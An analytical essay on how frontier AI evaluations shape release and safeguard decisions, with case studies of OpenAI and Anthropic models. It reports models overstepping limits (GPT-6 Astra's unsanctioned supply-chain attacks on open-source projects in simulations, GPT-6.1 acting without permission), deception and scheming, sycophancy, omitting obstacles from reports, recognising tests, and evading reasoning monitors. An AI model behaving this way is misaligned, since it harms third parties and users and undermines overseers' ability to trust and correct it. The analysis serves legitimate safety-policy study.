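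The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10%. If a model counts as dangerous when it doubles the odds, the trial would miss a dangerous model 64% of the time and find no effect from a harmless one about 95% of the time. A null result would then lower the chance of danger only to 7.0%, and the developer would keep the safeguards. If a model counts as dangerous only when it triples the odds, the same result would lower the chance to 3.1%, and the developer could remove them. Anthropic's threshold refers to models that "significantly assist" novices, which doesn't specify either definition.

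Results from computer-based tasks add to the uncertainty. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed both people with only the internet and experts. This finding and Hong's could both be correct, since knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

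Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results remained ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but it almost certainly meant the one Hong and colleagues had published six days earlier. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic described co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and Hong and colleagues name both organisations as funders. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic wrote in September 2025, two weeks after the last laboratory session, that the study "will gather evidence", though it may have been referring to the analysis.

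Anthropic also complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In this trial, participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the last session. When the results came out, Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6. One of the trial's researchers counted four frontier launches while it ran (METR, 2026). Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but setting up this trial took four people more than a year.

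A late result is more useful when it shows danger than when it shows safety. If a trial shows that last year's model helps novices build a virus, this year's stronger model presumably does too. But a finding that last year's model gives no such help can't be assumed to hold for a stronger one. A developer that already applies safeguards by default would change its choice only if a result showed they were unnecessary, and a slow trial is badly suited to showing that for the current model. This is probably why Anthropic could support the study, get the result and keep the same safeguards without obvious inconsistency.

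The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. This works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable, so it wouldn't help with models whose weights anyone can download. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models, and adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap.

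The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. That may help whoever next has to set a threshold.

### How much a clean result can prove

Even a quick test with a clear result may deserve less trust than it gets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a developer can conclude when a model gives no harmful answers to a set of harmful prompts. If the model would answer one such prompt in 100, testing 299 independent prompts keeps the chance of seeing no harmful answer below 5%. If it would answer one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 prompts, and for one in 10,000 they need nearly 30,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

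Kaur also shows how to set the required strength of evidence based on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. The developer who starts at a 10% chance of danger can remove the safeguards only if a clean result is at most 56% as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Suppose a dangerous model answers one harmful prompt in 1,000 and a safe one answers half as many. A clean run on a widely used suite of 520 prompts lowers the chance of danger only to 7.9%, which is not enough to remove the safeguards. The developer would need about 1,150 prompts without a harmful answer, or about 115 if both rates were ten times higher.

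Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence much faster. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then lowers the developer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. If the campaign would break 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the estimate only to 6.9%. Readers can't tell these cases apart when developers publish only how often attackers succeed. Kaur recommends that developers also try each method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. An expert's hundred related attempts should count as one campaign, since each attempt builds on the last.

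All of this assumes the model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, recorded more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass more often, and how much this weakens the test depends on what the developer uses it for.

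Suppose test recognition halves the share of dangerous models that the sharper test catches, from 80% to 40%. A flag still justifies adding safeguards for the developer who starts with a 4% chance of danger, but the test's gain per launch falls from 2.08 to 0.80. For the developer who starts at 10%, a pass now leaves a 6.9% chance of danger, so the safeguards should stay on and the test is worth nothing. If this developer doesn't know about the recognition and removes the safeguards, it is 0.75 worse off per launch than if it had never tested. Test recognition therefore harms decisions that rely on a pass more than decisions that rely on a flag.

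Small choices in how testers ask and score questions can also move a model across a threshold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) evaluated six leading models and, in a smaller experiment, compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored about 20 points safer on the open-ended version. On a general knowledge test, which is closer to a biology exam, models scored 9 points higher on multiple choice. A model that scores 57 on an open-ended biology test might score 66 on a multiple-choice version and trigger the example rule.

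The gap partly reflects scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. A developer's own scores depend on similar choices, so this explanation doesn't help it much. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would rank models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a range from 0 to 0.88, and Gringras concluded that nobody should base a launch decision on such a score. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, and nobody has shown that tests of dangerous abilities are equally sensitive to these choices. A developer can at least settle on the format and scoring method before testing, and run both the multiple-choice and open-ended versions to see whether they lead to the same action.

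### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic treats uncertainty differently at its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. Doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to treat it as if it had. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the threshold for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

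The difference could be reasonable. Suppose the step required at the higher threshold costs 30 instead of 5. The switching point rises to 35%, so at a 10% chance of danger the developer should take the step only if a test flags the model. At a cost of 5, it should take the step unless there is evidence that the model is safe. But this assumes the harm stays the same, and Anthropic believes novel weapons could do far more damage than known ones. If the harm is also ten times larger, the switching point falls to 3.5%, and a 10% chance of danger is again enough to justify the step. The best defence of Anthropic's position is that the Mythos models already have the lower threshold's safeguards, so a further step would prevent less harm than these figures assume.

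The evidence at this level is also thin. An outside review by MCNAIR pointed out that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on assessments of the model's advice and ideas by experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the finding. The threshold has also been reworded, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help.

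In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in abilities. A finding that one model is below the threshold is good evidence about the next model only if abilities grow gradually. If they jump, a developer may not learn that it needs stronger safeguards until it tests the finished model. It would then have to build them while customers wait, which raises the cost from 5 to 30.

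## Cases in which a result changed a release or its safeguards

In August 2026, tests suggested that Astra, an unfinished OpenAI model, needed stronger safeguards than the company had in place. OpenAI strengthened them and held back parts of the release in the meantime. The test results appear to have prompted these steps, though a delay that follows a bad result may have another cause. The results made a difference only if OpenAI would have acted differently after reassuring ones.

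### How to tell whether a result mattered

Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence that a result changed a release, because they can't see what the company would have done with a different result. The most useful evidence is a plan the company made before it saw the result. If it planned to launch in October and cancelled after a failed test, the plan shows roughly what it would have done after a pass. Dates also help, especially when the change came soon after the result and little else happened in between. The company's stated reason is weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to say. It counts for more if it is specific or embarrassing, or if the company gave something up by acting on it.

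A company may restrict a release or add safeguards for reasons other than a test result. A security incident may lead it to add the same safeguards that a test would have. A company short of computing capacity may limit access to an expensive model whatever the test results. Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes a company look responsible and advertises the model's abilities.

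In the running example, suppose that for a third of the models the sharper test flags, the developer would have added the safeguards anyway because of a recent incident. The test then changes the decision for only the other two thirds, so it is worth 1.39 per launch instead of 2.08. Outsiders see the same safeguards whether or not the test was the reason for them.

### GPT-6 Astra

After the Hugging Face break-in, the first of these cases, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed the work to resume case by case. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

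On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

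On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It said it was still holding back its largest planned training run and would change its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

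On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Its experts had supervised the model as it attacked a well-protected browser, but gave it no research ideas. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack. Investigators then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests. The evidence was therefore mixed, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

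OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. The launch version reviewed and patched code but refused more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw exists. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

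### Separating the evaluation from the break-in

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it slowed down. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both the break-in and the Astra evidence. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the break-in in order to harden its systems. The steps are easier to attribute one at a time:

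| Step | More likely cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping models in research clusters from running code or reaching the internet | Break-in | OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Break-in | OpenAI later linked the pause to it |
| Monitoring tool use in training and tests, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model | Break-in | Nobody was monitoring the model that broke in |
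| Monitoring all other tool use by Astra | Evaluation | OpenAI added this after the 7 August finding |
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | Evaluation | OpenAI announced it with the finding |
| Keeping the strongest cyber functions for testers | Evaluation | OpenAI gave Astra's abilities as the reason |

The monitoring is probably the most convincing sign that OpenAI took the result seriously, because it took a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work it monitored, by the company's estimate. OpenAI says it also delayed the release, but it hadn't announced a launch date, so the 27 days between the finding and the release don't show how long the delay was.

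The steps may also not divide cleanly between the two causes, because the break-in could have made OpenAI take the evaluation more seriously. The chief executive in the running example puts the chance of danger at 3.9% after a flag, and so ships the model unchanged. Suppose an incident then convinces them that a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm, not 100. The switching point falls from 5.9% to 2.9%, so the same flag now leads to safeguards, though neither the flag nor the incident would have been enough alone.

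Political pressure was also rising. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed security incidents involving their models, and that US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Ignoring a Critical finding would have been much riskier for OpenAI that month than a year earlier.

OpenAI's response also differed from its written rule, which called for a halt to development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet the new controls, and continued some smaller-scale training. But it acted when Critical was only a possibility, earlier than the rule required. By the time it confirmed the level, it had already judged the safeguards good enough for release, so the requirement to halt never applied to a confirmed Critical model.

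Eleven days after the finding, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin attributes the rewrite to both the break-in and Astra. OpenAI said that it had assessed Astra's safeguards under the existing framework, which eases the usual concern about changing a rule while a model is being judged by it. The rewrite is therefore better evidence that these events changed OpenAI's future rules than that they changed this release.

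### What the UK's tests found before the launch

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published its main findings on Astra's behaviour on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that it ran the tests before the public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, summarises the findings, so OpenAI knew about them when it released the model.

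AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities and using them to submit malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), the rate in AISI's later report was 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 12% and 29.2% rates probably come from different sets of scenarios.

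OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite of AISI's findings. In a test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI described Astra at launch as its best-aligned model yet, and there is no sign that AISI's findings changed the release. OpenAI had announced before the launch that it would monitor customers' use of Astra for unauthorised actions, and it says its experience of using the model internally informed the design of that monitoring.

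There were some grounds for giving AISI's result less weight. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be a simulation, so it may have behaved differently from how it would on real systems. AISI acknowledged this, but noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicion affected its behaviour.

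### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two areas compared with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the interview. The model did poorly on alignment tests. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain also said it showed high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

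This is the strongest public case because OpenAI had a launch month in mind, gave a specific and unflattering reason for its decision, and gave up a product customers wanted. Reece thought the news would disappoint people who were drawn to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5.

The other explanations are weaker here, but they matter. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Reece presumes that the company arranged the story so that nobody would expect the model there. That could explain why the news came out on 28 September, but not why the model was cancelled, since the company could have quietly moved an October launch it had never publicly promised. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, and this incident probably made the company more cautious.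 GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so cancelling an update was a much smaller loss than cancelling OpenAI's main model would have been.

It is unclear what rule OpenAI applied. The framework has no threshold for deception, but it does require safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable as its predecessor, so a version that ignored the limits of its task could have failed that requirement. OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that could block an Astra model from wider use by staff. It may have applied the safeguard requirement or these tests, or relied on its leaders' judgement.

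In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision but wanted more information about it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Of the seven parts of a complete decision rule, OpenAI has published the action and a rough description of the measure. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed it or failed badly.

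OpenAI's next release suggests that it does not hold back every model that does worse than its predecessor on an alignment test. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, which substantially reduced the omissions. The company therefore seems to weigh how serious a regression is and whether it can fix it easily. The Codex instructions are also a small example of a test result changing a safeguard, though few people would have noticed the change.

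AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reported more results on both models. The tests measured whether the models could find a way into a simulated company network on their own. Both models were already in use by then, so any response could only affect their safeguards.

### Two earlier cases at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software through Project Glasswing. The company cited a large increase in the model's hacking ability. AISI's tests supported this, showing a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better it was at finding them.

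Anthropic had no known date for a general release, but it normally sells its new models to the public, so it probably would have sold this one if the hacking results had been ordinary. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. The timing is consistent with Anthropic waiting for safeguards, but also with a shortage of computing capacity that had eased by June. News of a model too dangerous to sell was also good publicity in the meantime. The test results probably contributed to the restriction, but it is hard to say how much.

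The restriction may also have gained less time than Anthropic hoped. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all reserve their strongest cybersecurity versions for vetted users. If this has become the default, only a low score on a hacking test could change how a company releases such a model.

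In the other case, from 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic reported this advice in the system card for the finished model, explaining that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had since corrected this through further training. Anthropic then launched the finished model under level 3 safeguards, which it had adopted for other reasons.

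Anthropic changed a model after Apollo, an outside tester, advised against releasing it. Anthropic said that Apollo's findings largely matched its own tests on similar versions. If so, it would probably have retrained the model without Apollo's advice, because the advice made the problem harder to overlook but didn't reveal it.

The early test did leave Anthropic time to change the model. Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra, but it had only three days with a nearly finished version. The model behaved well in most runs. However, it remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, and such a result could hardly have changed the launch.

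| Model | Result | Planned action | Actual action | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability, then confirmed it | Release, with no announced date | Paused some work, added monitoring, delayed release, restricted the strongest functions | The Hugging Face break-in and political pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and less likely to ask permission | Release in October | Cancelled the release | Caution after another incident, and the low cost of skipping an update |
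| Claude Mythos Preview | Leap in hacking ability | Probably general release, judging by past practice | Gave access only to selected organisations | Limited computing capacity, and publicity |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Apollo found frequent scheming and advised against deployment | Further training, then release | Corrected the fault and released a later version | Anthropic's own tests had already found the problem |

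### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor sample of how developers respond to bad results, because a company that sees a bad result and releases the model anyway has little reason to publicize it. Launches cancelled on safety grounds are more likely to become public, since companies have a reason to announce them and customers would ask about the missing model.

Public reports can make a developer seem to act on its test results more often than it does. In the running example, suppose the developer adds safeguards to only 64 of the 128 models that the sharper test flags, and ships the other 64 unchanged. Suppose also that the public hears about nine in ten of the flags that led to action, but only one in ten of those that didn't. Outsiders would then know of about 58 flags that the developer acted on and 6 that it ignored. They would conclude that it follows its rule 90% of the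 time, when the true figure is 50%, and would value the test at 1.87 per launch when it is worth 1.04.

System cards reduce this bias, because developers use them to report some results that didn't stop a launch. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and released the model anyway. It said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit", but didn't give the limit. Such results tend to be deep in a very long document, though. Gooding points out that Astra's launch announcement left out AISI's findings, although they were in the system card. Decisions to go ahead despite warnings are also much easier to find when an outside tester publishes its own account.

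The bias can also run in the other direction. Developers often respond to a bad result by retraining the model or tightening a filter months before launch, and they may not think the change worth reporting. The public knows about the fault in the early version of Opus 4 only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Public cases therefore understate how often tests improve a model through small repairs, and they probably overstate how often tests lead companies to make large sacrifices such as cancelling a launch.

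An outsider would need a list of all the bad results, including those that changed nothing, to work out how often a developer acts on them. AISI's list of its publications is a partial substitute, since it covers models from several companies, including tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Each entry describes what the testers did or found in a sentence or two, and none mentions a change to a release. Such short descriptions might well leave that out, and AISI may not know what a company would otherwise have done. Developers do know what they had planned, and could record the planned launch, the result and the eventual decision for every model they test.

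## Commercial pressure and fixed release plans

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra with fairly little loss, because its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. A launch is harder to give up when a rival is about to release a similar model, or when business partners have planned around the date. In those cases, an equally worrying evaluation result may change nothing, because the developer would lose too much by acting on it.

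### How pressure reduces the value of a test

In the running example, a flag from the sharper test puts the chance of danger at 25%. Safeguards prevent 85 units of harm if the model is dangerous, so they prevent 21.25 per flagged model on average, and the developer adds them if they cost less than that. They have usually cost 5 so far. Suppose that adding them also delays the launch, and let c be the combined cost of safeguards and delay. In 1,000 launches the test flags 128 models, 32 of them dangerous, so it is worth 2.72 − 0.128c per launch. (If c is below 3.4, the developer adds safeguards without any test and the formula no longer applies.)

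| Cost of safeguards and delay (c) | What the developer does after a flag | Value of the test per launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | adds safeguards | 2.08 |
| 10 | adds safeguards | 1.44 |
| 20 | adds safeguards | 0.16 |
| above 21.25 | ships unchanged | 0 |

The value declines steadily, but the developer's behaviour changes abruptly. At a cost of 20 the developer adds safeguards after every flag, and at 22 it never does. Outsiders who judge the developer by its record may therefore get no warning that pressure has been increasing.

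Longer delays usually cost more. If the filters cost 5 and each week of waiting costs another 4, the developer will wait only if the filters take about four weeks or less. If a rival's launch doubles the weekly cost, the limit falls to two weeks.

These figures assume that the developer counts all the harm, but much of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. If the developer counts only a share s of the harm, safeguards on a flagged model are worth 21.25 × s to it. If safeguards cost 5, a flag no longer changes the developer's decision once s falls below about 24%, and the public loses the 2.08 that the test could have been worth. Neither indifference nor cost has to be extreme when the two combine. A developer that counts half the harm stops acting on flags when safeguards cost more than 10.6.

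Some of the cost of a delay may not be a loss to society. If a delay costs the developer 20, but 15 of that is business that moves to a rival, society loses only 5. The developer can then have a commercial reason to ignore a flag that the public would want it to act on.

### When the date can't move

Under a fixed release plan, the date and form of a launch will not change whatever the evaluations show. This is the limiting case of a high c, and it makes every test worthless for decisions about that launch.

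Few plans are fixed against every possible result, though. At a cost of 30, the sharper test is worth nothing, because the developer would change its plan only if the chance of danger were above 35%, and a flagged model has only a 25% chance of being dangerous. A perfect test would still be worth 2.2 per launch, because it would identify the 40 dangerous models with certainty. Executives who call a launch date fixed would presumably still cancel given overwhelming evidence of a disaster. In practice, whether test results could change the plan depends on how strong the evidence would have to be and whether the company's tests could ever produce it.

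A company can also fix the release date and leave other decisions open, such as which safeguards to use. If the filters are ready and cost 5, the developer can launch on the planned day and still switch them on after the test flags the model, so the test keeps its full value of 2.08. If the filters arrive late, when a fifth of the harm and a fifth of the safeguards' cost would already have occurred, the test is worth 1.66. The test loses all its value only if the company also won't change the safeguards, or can't because it has published the model's weights. So if critics show that a company would have launched on the same day regardless of the results, the tests had no value for choosing the date, but they may still have had value for choosing the safeguards.

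### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o before its launch that May. Employees told the paper that the company's leaders set the launch date and that the team testing for catastrophic risks had to fit its work into about a week. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team accepted that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach.

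The launch party is less damning than it sounds, because the sharper test passes 872 of every 1,000 models. A developer could sensibly book a venue in advance and still cancel if the test flagged its model. In August 2024 OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, which rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest rating the company's rules then allowed for a launch. Longer testing might well have led to the same decision. The employees' account is better evidence that the launch date determined the testing than that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result.

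In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. Former staff also complained that the company often tested earlier versions of models rather than the released ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

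Both accounts could be accurate. Automation speeds up running and scoring tests, but it may not replace the months a person spends getting to know a model and discovering by chance something nobody had thought to test. Outside testers still get little time, as Apollo found with GPT-6 Astra.

A rushed test also gives leaders better grounds for overruling it. Suppose it catches 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. If safeguards cost 5, the test is worth 1.12 per launch instead of 2.08. Only 17% of the models it flags are dangerous, so a flag justifies safeguards only if they cost less than about 14.7. If they cost 15, the rushed test is worth nothing, while the longer test is still worth 0.80 per launch.

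### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the most openly documented case of OpenAI launching a model despite testers' doubts. OpenAI rolled it out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, and later explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

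The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.
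- It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's, a method known as A/B testing. They seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

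The user data was a poor guide here because people tend to enjoy flattery. Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that users prefer 90% of the sycophantic updates to the old model but only 50% of the others. A favourable A/B test would raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 17%. OpenAI was reassured by the favourable result, but on these assumptions it should have been slightly more worried.

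OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, so this is not a clear case of a fixed release plan. The commercial influence was less direct. The company measured success partly by whether people liked the product, and it gave a favourable number more weight than a vague warning. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it is unclear whether it would have ignored a failed one.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A company can reverse an update this way when the model runs on its own servers. That is a reasonable argument for trying small updates on the public when the harm is mild and reversible, but a much weaker one when the update might help someone make a weapon.

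OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to build sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. The promise about behaviour problems is the most important because it means the kind of warning OpenAI had overridden could now block a launch. It sets no threshold, so much still depends on who judges the warning. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and other faults is at least consistent with the promise.

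### Clauses tied to competitors

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

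Rivals can influence the decision even if OpenAI never uses this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers factors including the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look adequate without any announcement.

Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what already exists. Blocking attackers prevents less harm if they can use a rival's model instead. In the example, at a cost of 5, safeguards on a flagged model stop being worthwhile once more than about 76% of the blocked attackers would switch. The arithmetic is the same as for a developer that counts less than 24% of the harm, but the reason is more respectable, because even a developer that counts every victim would reach this conclusion.

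But if every developer reasons this way, they can all end up without safeguards. Suppose two developers have similar models, so that both are dangerous or neither is, and after testing there is a 25% chance that both are. Suppose also that four in five attackers blocked by one developer would switch to the other's model.

| Who adds safeguards | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
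| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One developer | 4.25 | 5 | −0.75 |
| Both | 42.5 | 10 | 32.5 |

The second developer to add safeguards prevents 38.25 units of harm, so it would want to add them if it counted at least 13% of that harm in its decision. The outcome depends on whether the first developer can trust the second to follow, and whether the second cares enough about the harm to do so.

Anthropic's clause originally applied only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund describe how the second version of the policy extended it to cases in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements if its models would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

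Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them because of competitors. It now starts with a smaller set of promises that it keeps regardless, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and adds stricter ones depending on its rivals. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic sets out three situations in which competitors affect its own duties:

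| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
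| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's working definition of a "highly capable" model is demanding. The model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

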